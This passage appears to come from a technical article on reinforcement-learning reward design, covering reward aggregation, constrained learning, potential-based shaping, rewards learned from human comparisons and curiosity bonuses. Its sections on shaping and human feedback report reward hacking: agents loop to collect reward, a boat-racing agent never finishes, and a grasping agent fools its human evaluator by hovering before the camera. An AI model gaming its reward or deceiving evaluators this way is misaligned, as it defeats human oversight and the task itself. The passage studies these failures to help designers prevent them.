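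An agent that maximises its highest single reward has no reason to save energy or avoid damage on the way, because no other reward counts. The designer also has to make sure that reaching the goal gives a higher reward than anything else.

A similar objective suits a language model that makes several attempts at a problem when the user keeps only the best one. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the expected best return among $k$ attempts. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The first is better for a single attempt, but with four attempts the second has an expected best score of about 0.76. *MaxCode* (2026) uses the maximum reward as the objective in a search for more efficient programs, and adds the best reward so far to the state so that the search can take earlier solutions into account.

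### Changing the Bellman equation

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original state and rewards. They observe that many ways of combining rewards can be computed like the discounted sum, by starting with some numbers, updating them with one reward at a time, and applying a formula at the end. For the mean, the numbers are a count and a sum. Working backwards through A gives (count, sum) pairs of (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 10), so the mean is 10/3. A network can learn to predict the count and sum of the rewards still to come, using a Bellman-like equation for each. Also tracking the sum of squared rewards gives the variance and the Sharpe ratio.

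This avoids a larger state but introduces other problems. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the average of a maximum is not the maximum of averages, and their version of PPO optimises the combination of expected rewards rather than the expected value of the combination. They argue that both objectives are useful, but a designer has to know which one the algorithm uses.

Even without randomness, an agent that considers only future rewards can make the wrong choice. Suppose the objective is the mean reward, the agent has already received one reward of −10, and it can either finish with a reward of 2 or take two more steps with rewards of 1 and 2. The shorter future has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. But over the whole episode, the shorter option gives a mean of −4 and the longer one about −2.3. The maximum and minimum don't have this problem in a deterministic environment, because raising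 the maximum or minimum of the future rewards can never lower that of the whole episode.

Tang and colleagues repeated the stock-market test and reported that their method had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 in the test years, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the step-by-step approximation. The standard deviations across five training runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so the results are only weak evidence that Tang and colleagues' method is better.

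### How a wrong choice shows in behaviour

Tang and colleagues trained simulated robots with the same rewards but different ways of combining them. A lander trained on the discounted sum landed smoothly. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards, the lander stayed in the air until the episode ended. Landing produces a large reward and crashing a large penalty, so hovering kept the variance low. A lander trained on the maximum reward thrust aggressively and landed hard.

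Training on the minimum reward made the lander descend cautiously, which may be what a designer wants. But the same objective failed on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Hopper's lowest rewards usually came from the penalty for using its motors, so it stopped using them and fell over. A four-legged robot trained on the maximum reward ran so fast that it rolled over.

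These failures can look like poor training, but the agents were doing what their objectives rewarded, so more training would not help. A designer can spot the problem by separately measuring how well the agent achieves its purpose, for example by counting safe landings, and by looking at the sequence of rewards. If an agent meant to deliver as many parcels as possible produces sequence A when C is available, its objective may put too much weight on steadiness. If it produces sequence B, the objective probably rewards peaks.

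### Setting a limit and learning its price

Sometimes the designer wants as much reward as possible while keeping some cost, such as collisions, within a budget. The constrained problem is to maximise the expected return $J_r(\pi)$ while keeping the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ at or below $d$. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which applies the method to autonomous driving, writes it as

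$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price for breaking the limit. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Existing algorithms need little change beyond replacing the usual advantage with the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage.

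The penalty weight on risk can swing back and forth. In the earlier foraging example, the agent chooses the riskier option A while the weight is below 50. This breaks the risk limit, so the weight rises. Above 50, the agent switches to the safer option B, and the weight falls again. Over time, the agent may choose each option about half the time, which is the best mixture. But if training stops at an arbitrary moment, the final policy could always choose A, which breaks the limit, or always choose B, which is needlessly cautious.

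Several methods reduce these swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's method also takes into account how large the violation is and how fast it is changing, as an industrial controller would. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates and compensates for disturbances, and includes the earlier update rules as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a harder case, in which a network learns a separate penalty weight for each state. In this case, the usual update made training fluctuate severely and lowered the final return. A modified version trained stably and learned safe, effective policies on all eight test tasks.

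Because the limit applies to the average cost, one serious accident in a hundred runs can count the same as a minor accident in every run. The agent may also break the limit many times while it is still learning the penalty for doing so.

### Several rewards, or the pattern of visits

With a vector reward, such as separate scores for speed and quietness, each entry still has an ordinary Bellman equation, so a network can learn all the values together. But these values alone don't determine which policy to choose, so the designer has to supply a rule for comparing lists of values, or train several policies and pick one.

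A designer can also score an agent by how often it visits each part of the environment. The occupancy measure consists of the discounted visit frequencies that Abel and colleagues used in their algorithm, counted here for each transition. The ordinary return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, but other functions of them can express goals such as dividing time evenly between two rooms.

One way to optimise such a function is to recompute the reward during training. If a cleaning robot spends 80% of its time in room 1, the designer temporarily rewards visits to room 2, trains a policy on that reward, and mixes it with the earlier policies. This works best when the function has no separate peaks where training could get stuck. But the score depends on average behaviour across runs, so a robot that picks one room by coin toss each morning and stays there all day can score as well as one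 that cleans both.

Subramani and colleagues proved that functions of occupancy measures can express exactly the same policy rankings as functions of the expected returns from several rewards. Expressing all of these rankings through expected returns may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. For the corridor robot, with 11 cells and three moves, that would be 363 rewards.

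### Formulas and automata

For a task such as "reach the door and never enter the laboratory", the designer can write a formula in temporal logic and train the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying it. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress on the task. If the episode ends at the door, the automaton needs three states: under way, succeeded and failed. Its current state is added to the agent's state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for success.

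The designer no longer has to choose reward sizes, but the agent gets no credit for partial success. Rules about an unlimited future are also hard to learn from experience. For example, a robot that passes the laboratory at every step and enters with probability 0.0001 each time will almost certainly enter eventually, so it scores 0 on the rule "never enter", while a robot that never enters scores 1. Yet the first robot has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without entering. No test of fixed length can reliably distinguish a perfect policy from every policy that is almost perfect. Changing the rule to "do not enter within 1,000 steps" avoids this problem, because the two robots then score about 0.9 and 1.

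Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose dropping reward altogether. Their planner maximises the probability $\kappa$ of reaching a goal before breaking a constraint:

$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[g\,c + (1-g)\,c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa(x')\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ achieves the goal, and $c$ is the probability that it breaks no constraint. Among equally reliable policies, the planner picks the fastest. It also records when and where it predicts success or failure, so that it can combine plans and check them. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that maximising reward makes combining and checking plans harder. But their equation has the same form as a Bellman equation with reward $gc$ and a discount of $(1-g)c$ that varies from step to step. Their method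 therefore differs from ordinary reinforcement learning more in what it records than in which goals it can express.

### When to enlarge the state and keep a sum

If the designer can compute the score from one finished run, and a short summary of the past is enough to do so, it is usually easier to add that summary to the state and keep a sum of rewards. This works for the maximum, the minimum, the Sharpe ratio of a run and many logical rules with a time limit. It also works in random environments and with standard software. The median is harder because no summary of fixed size is enough in general. Scores based on average state visits and limits on average cost depend on other runs as well, so they need methods designed for them.

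Discounting can break the conversion. With a discount of 0.8, rewarding new records gives B a return of $0.8^2 \times 9 = 5.76$ and C a return of 6, so C wins although B has the higher maximum. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that step-by-step improvements add up exactly only without discounting, and suggests giving the whole score as a reward at the end as the simplest alternative. This preserves the ranking if all episodes have the same length, but the agent receives no reward until the episode ends.

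## Rewarding intermediate steps

Changing how training combines rewards doesn't help an agent that hasn't earned any yet, such as the corridor robot before it first reaches the door. The usual solution is reward shaping, a technique inspired by animal training, in which the designer also rewards the agent for progress.

Suppose the designer pays the robot 0.1 for every step to the right. A robot that walks straight to the door now has a return of about 1.87, of which 0.96 comes from its ten forward steps and 0.91 from the delivery. But stepping back costs nothing, and afterwards the robot can earn the same forward step again. If it steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 for ever, its return is

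$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 5.03$$

The best policy does slightly better, with a return of about 5.41. It walks to cell 9, next to the door, and then moves back and forth between cells 8 and 9 without ever delivering anything.

A smaller reward for each forward step would avoid this. In this corridor, delivering is still best if each forward step earns 0.02. But with a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the step reward would have to be about ten times smaller, because the later rewards from a loop are discounted less. To choose a safe amount, the designer would have to know which loop in the environment earns the most reward, and that is hard to find in larger environments.

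Agents found such loops early on. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres (account quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In a better-known case from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same few targets and never finished the race.

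### Paying for the change in a score

A solution came in 1999. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving every state a score, called its potential $\Phi(s)$, and paying the agent only for the discounted change in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A step to a better state earns something, and a step back has to repay it. Over a run of $N$ steps, the payments add up to

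$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards telescopes, because the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount, at the same discount, when it leaves. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the run goes on forever, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change where it started, so this total is the same for every policy, and the shaping cannot make one policy better than another.

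In the corridor, let the potential be $k/10$ in cell $k$ and zero once the robot has entered the door. Stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 gives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.099$. Stepping back gives $-0.1$ one step later, so the loop's discounted total is $0.099 - 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0$. A robot that walks straight to the door receives between 0.091 and 0.099 for each of its first nine steps. On the tenth step, it receives the delivery reward of 1 minus 0.9, the potential of cell 9. Its return is 0.914, the same as without shaping, but it now gets useful feedback from its first step.

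The Bellman equation gives the same result one decision at a time. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the best $Q^*$ in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

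This is the Bellman equation for an agent whose reward is $r + F$. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action doesn't change. As Klassen notes, the same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

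Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, only an added reward based on a potential is safe, because any other added reward changes the best policy in some environments. A flat 0.02 per forward step is not based on a potential. It is safe in this corridor, but the designer had to know the corridor to establish that. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the original result, that potential-based rewards are safe, to work by Porteus in 1975. According to the same notes, the converse depends on an assumption about which transitions are possible.

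### When the episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ at the end of a run, and this term does not vanish in a finite episode. The agent can then increase its total reward by ending the episode in a state with a high score.

Suppose the designer doubles the potential to $k/5$, sets it to zero at the door, and stops every episode after 50 steps. If the robot is standing in cell 9 when time runs out, that cell's potential of 1.8 is never subtracted from its return. The return is then $0.99^{50} \times 1.8$, or about 1.09, which is more than the 0.914 for delivering.

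*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to curiosity bonuses and describes a correction due to Grześ. The designer treats the potential as zero at the last step of every episode, regardless of where the agent is or why the episode ended. The waiting robot then loses the 1.8 on its last step, and its return drops to zero.

### Choosing the potential

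The theorem allows any potential, but some help much more than others. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which in the corridor is 1 in cell 9, 0.99 in cell 8, and so on. With the delivery reward included, every forward step earns exactly zero and staying put or stepping back earns less, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would walk straight to the door.

In practice, the potential is a rough estimate of the optimal values, since a designer who knew them would not need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues tested such an estimate in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. They estimated the value of a cell as −d/0.8, where d is its distance from the goal. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had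 collected.

Potential-based shaping mainly changes where the agent's search begins. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down learning, but it doesn't change the task.

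Potential-based shaping can slow learning considerably. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its benefit depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can improve it. Adding a constant $c$ changes every shaping reward by $-(1-\gamma)c$. Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero, and the designer subtracts 1 from the potential of every cell. Staying in cell 0 now gives a reward of +0.01. If the robot happens to try that first, staying looks better than the moves it has not tried, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate will keep staying there. If the designer adds 1 instead, staying gives −0.01, so the robot tries something else. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the robot is likely to find it sooner when the designer adds 1.

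### Paying for being somewhere

Many designers reward the agent for the score itself instead of the change in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts the two forms. In the corridor, a reward of $k/10$ at each step makes staying in cell 9 indefinitely worth $0.9/(1-0.99) = 90$. Smaller rewards of this kind may seem likely to do little harm, since they still direct the agent to states that a person would consider good.

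Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a counterexample with three states. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. To picture the example, imagine a courier robot that waits for orders, carries parcels and delivers them. It has two actions, move and stay:

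- While it waits, which Marklund and colleagues call the common state, the reward is 0. Choosing move takes the robot to the carrying state with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise it keeps waiting.
- Carrying is the instrumental goal, and it costs 1 per step. Move leads to delivery, while stay keeps the robot carrying.
- Delivery is the terminal goal, with a large reward $M$. The robot then returns to waiting.

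The objective is the long-run average reward per step. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy always moves. It spends about 98% of its time waiting and just under 1% in each of the other states, so its average reward is $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$, or about 0.97. The worst policy picks up a parcel and carries it forever, so its average reward is −1.

| State | True reward | Value, relative to waiting | Proxy reward |
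|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying | −1 | 97.06 | 5 |
| Delivered | 100 | 99.03 | 100 |

Value here means the optimal relative value, $V_*$, which measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from starting in that state. Carrying has a high value despite its negative reward, because delivery is one step away.

If the designer gives the robot a proxy reward of 5 for carrying and gets everything else right, always moving has an average proxy reward of about 1.03, while carrying forever has an average of 5. An agent that maximises the proxy never delivers, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. The reward for delivery is still twenty times the reward for carrying, but the robot must then wait about a hundred steps after each delivery. Any proxy reward for carrying above 0.99 is enough to make the robot carry forever.

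Marklund and colleagues define this kind of error exactly. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward with value if, after rescaling by some $c > 0$ and shifting by some constant $k$, it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

The degree of conflation is $\beta$ ($0 < \beta \le 1$). It is about 0.06 for the proxy in the table. In this environment, carrying forever becomes the best policy once $\beta$ exceeds roughly 0.02.

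Their first theorem generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. How large and how small depends on that minimum, and in a given environment a small enough amount of conflation does no harm. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, a designer who kept $\beta$ below 0.02 would still get deliveries.

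Potential-based shaping avoids the problem even if its potential is $V_*$. The courier would then gain about 97 for picking up a parcel and nothing for holding it. Over a long run, these gains and the losses that follow average out to zero.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

People who write rewards by hand can be careful to pay for changes. It is harder to take that care when the reward comes from people's judgements, which is how designers often proceed when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used this approach to train agents on nine video games without showing them the score. Building on a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, they repeated three steps:

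1. An annotator watches two clips of the agent playing, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the one closer to the intended goal. The annotator can also call them equal, or discard the pair.
2. A network called the reward model gives each moment of play a reward $\hat r$. Training adjusts these rewards to predict the annotator's choices.
3. The agent trains on the predicted rewards and so produces new clips.

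If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the model takes the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 to be

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

With sums of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. The method needs little human time, since the largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons, around nine hours of work, for 50 million steps of play. The agents also started from recordings of an expert player, and they outperformed humans in Pong and Enduro.

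The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward earned during it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple case where this is implausible. A robot in a grid has to reach a treasure, and neither of two clips shows it getting there. The formula implies that a person should be indifferent between the clips, but most people would pick the one in which the robot moves towards the treasure.

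Marklund and colleagues model such a person as judging a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, $\sum_t r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$. Suppose this person compares pairs of single-step clips that start in the same state. The starting state's reward cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. But the standard formula attributes the choice to the rewards of those states. Given unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals $V_*$ plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1.

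A third theorem applies this to the courier. If the reward is learned from such comparisons, the agent carries its parcel forever whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is about 1.01 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. With $M = 100$, the learned reward for carrying is 97 per step, against an average of about 1.9 for delivering. Longer clips would include more of the true reward, so the learned reward would be a blend, which can still cause the same failure.

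The argument depends on what people are judging when they choose. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and others on people who judge how good an action was compared with the best available one. A reward learned from such judgements is the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. This equals the expected value of the true reward plus $\gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which is potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, $V^*$, so the optimal policies don't change. In experiments, however, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

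### The agent on the ladder

The best-known example of an agent stuck at an intermediate step comes from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues observe that in a video of this agent, the predicted reward is high while the agent moves up the ladder. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting predicted reward without making the arrest.

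These agents fit the theory, but anticipated value may not be the whole explanation. In most of the experiments, a program chose between clips using the game's real score, so its choices did not reflect anticipated value. Ibarz and colleagues point to imprecise timing. The reward model learns that a clip was good but not which moment made it good, so it can assign some of the reward for getting a key to the climb just before it.

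The runs with human annotators give stronger evidence that people reward the means to a goal. In Pong and Breakout, annotators favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, though the goal was to score points. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Beamrider, however, human comparisons worked better than the program's, probably because the annotators were rewarding useful intermediate steps. There was only one human-labelled run to examine for each reward model, and 5% to 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which alone did significant damage in Montezuma's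 Revenge.

The exploits lasted only when the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. While annotators were still comparing clips, they saw the agent's new tricks and rated them lower, and the reward model adapted. This correction works as long as people can recognise the tricks. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object.

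### Where paying for means is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues use their example to identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: the agent cannot often return to high-reward states, and it can often visit or remain in other states that have high value but a true reward well below average. The corridor meets both conditions, since entering the door ends the episode while cell 9 is always available. The ladder does too, because the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely.

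The first condition matters a lot in the courier example. If orders arrive with probability 0.5 per step instead of 0.01, the robot stops delivering only when the proxy reward for carrying exceeds 33, rather than 0.99. If every intermediate step happens only once, as on an assembly line that always moves on, the agent has nothing to repeat.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer. A reward function learned from therapists' comparisons might reward each short success, but a cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards. The policy that collects the most reward could then be to repeat one-minute exercises indefinitely. Similarly, an agent rewarded for steps towards shutting itself down has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps.

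How often this happens in practice is an open question. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Most real proxies fall outside the theorem, but the courier fails whenever the reward for carrying exceeds 0.99, whether or not the proxy fits the definition.

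Van Roy describes a possible remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The designer fits a reward function and a value function together, using the formula that adds the value of each clip's last state, rather than attributing people's choices to reward alone. The agent then trains only on the reward function. Comparisons between single steps from the same state reveal only value, because the shared reward cancels, so some comparisons have to involve clips that earn different rewards along the way.

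## Adding a bonus for novelty or surprise

Potential-based shaping only helps if the designer can tell which states are closer to the goal. In an unfamiliar environment, the designer may not know this. They can instead reward the agent for reaching situations it has not encountered before, in the hope that it finds the task's reward along the way.

### Why random moves are not enough

The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Moving only at random, the corridor robot would need about 15,000 steps on average to reach a door at cell 100, compared with 165 for the door at cell 10. That is still manageable, because a wrong move sets the robot back by at most one cell. If every wrong move instead sent it back to cell 0, as a fatal mistake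 does in many games, the robot would have to make ten correct moves in a row by luck to reach cell 10. That would take about 89,000 steps on average, and reaching cell 20 would take about five billion.

The video game Montezuma's Revenge, the standard test for exploration methods, is hard in this way. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. A random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room, one of 24 in the first level, once every few million.

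### Counting visits

The oldest kind of bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. A common choice is $b(s) = 1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits so far. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so a robot that stays in cell 0 can soon earn a larger bonus by moving to a less-visited cell.

Counting breaks down when the agent sees camera images, because exactly the same image seldom appears twice. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If the model were a simple tally, in which the image made up $\hat N$ of $\hat n$ observations,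 these would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$. Solving for $\hat N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For an image that made up 2 of 100 observations, $\rho$ is 0.02, $\rho'$ is 3/101, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2. A good density model gives a fairly high probability to a new image that resembles familiar ones. Observing that image barely changes its probability, so the pseudo-count is high and the bonus is low. With this bonus, an agent explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and reached a best score of 6,600.

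### Rewarding prediction errors

Another approach is to have the agent predict what will happen next and reward it for being wrong. Predicting every pixel works badly, because small irrelevant details can dominate the error. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), first learns which details matter:

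1. An encoder turns each observation $s_t$ into a list of features, $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An inverse model takes the features before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took. Its errors train the encoder, so the features come to represent things that the agent's actions affect.
3. A forward model predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$, from the current features and the action.
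4. The agent receives the forward model's squared error, $\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$, as its bonus.

Leaves moving in the wind give no clue to the robot's last action, so the encoder can ignore them.

Random Network Distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, uses two networks to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar observations. The first, $f$, has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers that have no meaning in themselves. The second, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the remaining error, $\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\|^2$, which tends to be small for familiar observations and large for new ones. The correct output depends only on the current observation, not on what happens next, so the agent earns no extra bonus just because the next event is random.

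### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

These bonuses fade over training. Once the first rooms of a game are familiar, an agent earns little for crossing them again, even if unexplored rooms lie beyond. In *Never Give Up* (2020), Badia and colleagues therefore combined two kinds of novelty:

$$b_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K_i} + c} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, L\}$$

The first factor measures novelty within the current episode. The agent compares the features of its current observation with those it has stored since the episode began and finds the $k$ nearest. Each neighbour gets a similarity $K_i$, which is 1 for an exact match and close to 0 for a distant one. The constant $c$ is small. If four neighbours match exactly and the others are far away, the factor is about 1/2, the same as a count-based bonus on the fourth visit. The memory starts empty in every episode,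 so the agent can earn this part of the bonus again each time.

The second factor measures novelty over all of training. It uses the RND error, rescaled so that an average error gives $\alpha_t = 1$. The factor multiplies the episodic bonus by up to $L$ in places the agent has rarely reached in any episode, and it never reduces that bonus.

### What the bonuses achieved in games

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how far an agent could get on curiosity alone. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only with +1 for each step it stays alive gets a high score.

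Agents using features from an inverse model outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides of Pong, they learned to avoid losing the ball without any reward for doing so, and their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down. Agents also avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

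The researchers suggest that curiosity works so well in these games because designers lead players through a game by showing them new things. The results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks that nobody designed to be interesting. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

They also tested adding a curiosity bonus to a task's reward. Agents in a maze of nine rooms received +1 for reaching the room furthest from their start. Without the bonus, no agent reached the goal in any trial, so there was no reward to learn from. With it, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

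The RND experiments added bonuses to the game score in six Atari games with sparse rewards. Each agent trained on about two billion frames. The results for four of the games were:

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| PPO with forward-prediction error | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
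| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. On Gravitar and Solaris, the bonus made little difference.

However, the agent seldom finished the first level. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys instead of using them on easier doors for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus is enough for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions, but not for long-term plans.

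Other researchers questioned how much of the progress came from the bonuses. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added different bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained each version on 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, where all the bonuses beat ε-greedy exploration and the pseudo-count from 2016 did as well as the newer ones, scoring about 5,000. On the other sparse-reward games, the bonuses had no visible advantage over ε-greedy, which was clearly the best method on Gravitar.

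On easier games, bonuses tended to lower performance. Pseudo-counts reduced scores in every game of a standard training set except Seaquest, while RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only matched ε-greedy. A later version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga et al., 2020), covers the whole Atari suite and attributes recent gains in Montezuma's Revenge more to changes in network architecture than to better exploration.

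This comparison shows that success in one game is poor evidence that a bonus will help elsewhere. It doesn't refute the RND result, because it used about a tenth as many frames and left out other techniques from the RND paper that had been critical to the final score.

### The noisy television and the blank wall

The corridor robot can't learn to predict the random pictures on its screen, so a bonus for prediction error never fades there. If watching earns a bonus of $x$ per step, watching forever gives a return of $100x$. Once the rest of the corridor is familiar, this exceeds the return of 0.914 for delivering whenever $x$ is above 0.0092. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

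In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues built a literal version by adding a television to their maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. Using features from an inverse model did not prevent the problem, probably because the agent's own action changed the picture, so the picture helped reveal which action the agent had taken.

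The same thing happened by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. The game was set to repeat the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. As a result, an agent near the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. The agent with the forward-prediction bonus went back and forth between two rooms, which helps explain its score of 400.

Rewarding accurate predictions instead causes the opposite failure. A robot can face a blank wall, predict that it will see a blank wall, and always be right. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) discusses this failure, usually called the dark-room problem. Rewarding predictability can make sense where the surroundings keep changing on their own. In one of the paper's test environments, butterflies move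 at random around a grid, and an agent can make its world more predictable by catching them. But in a maze where nothing else moves, standing anywhere is already as predictable as possible, so the agent has no reason to look for the exit.

### Rewarding what the agent can still learn

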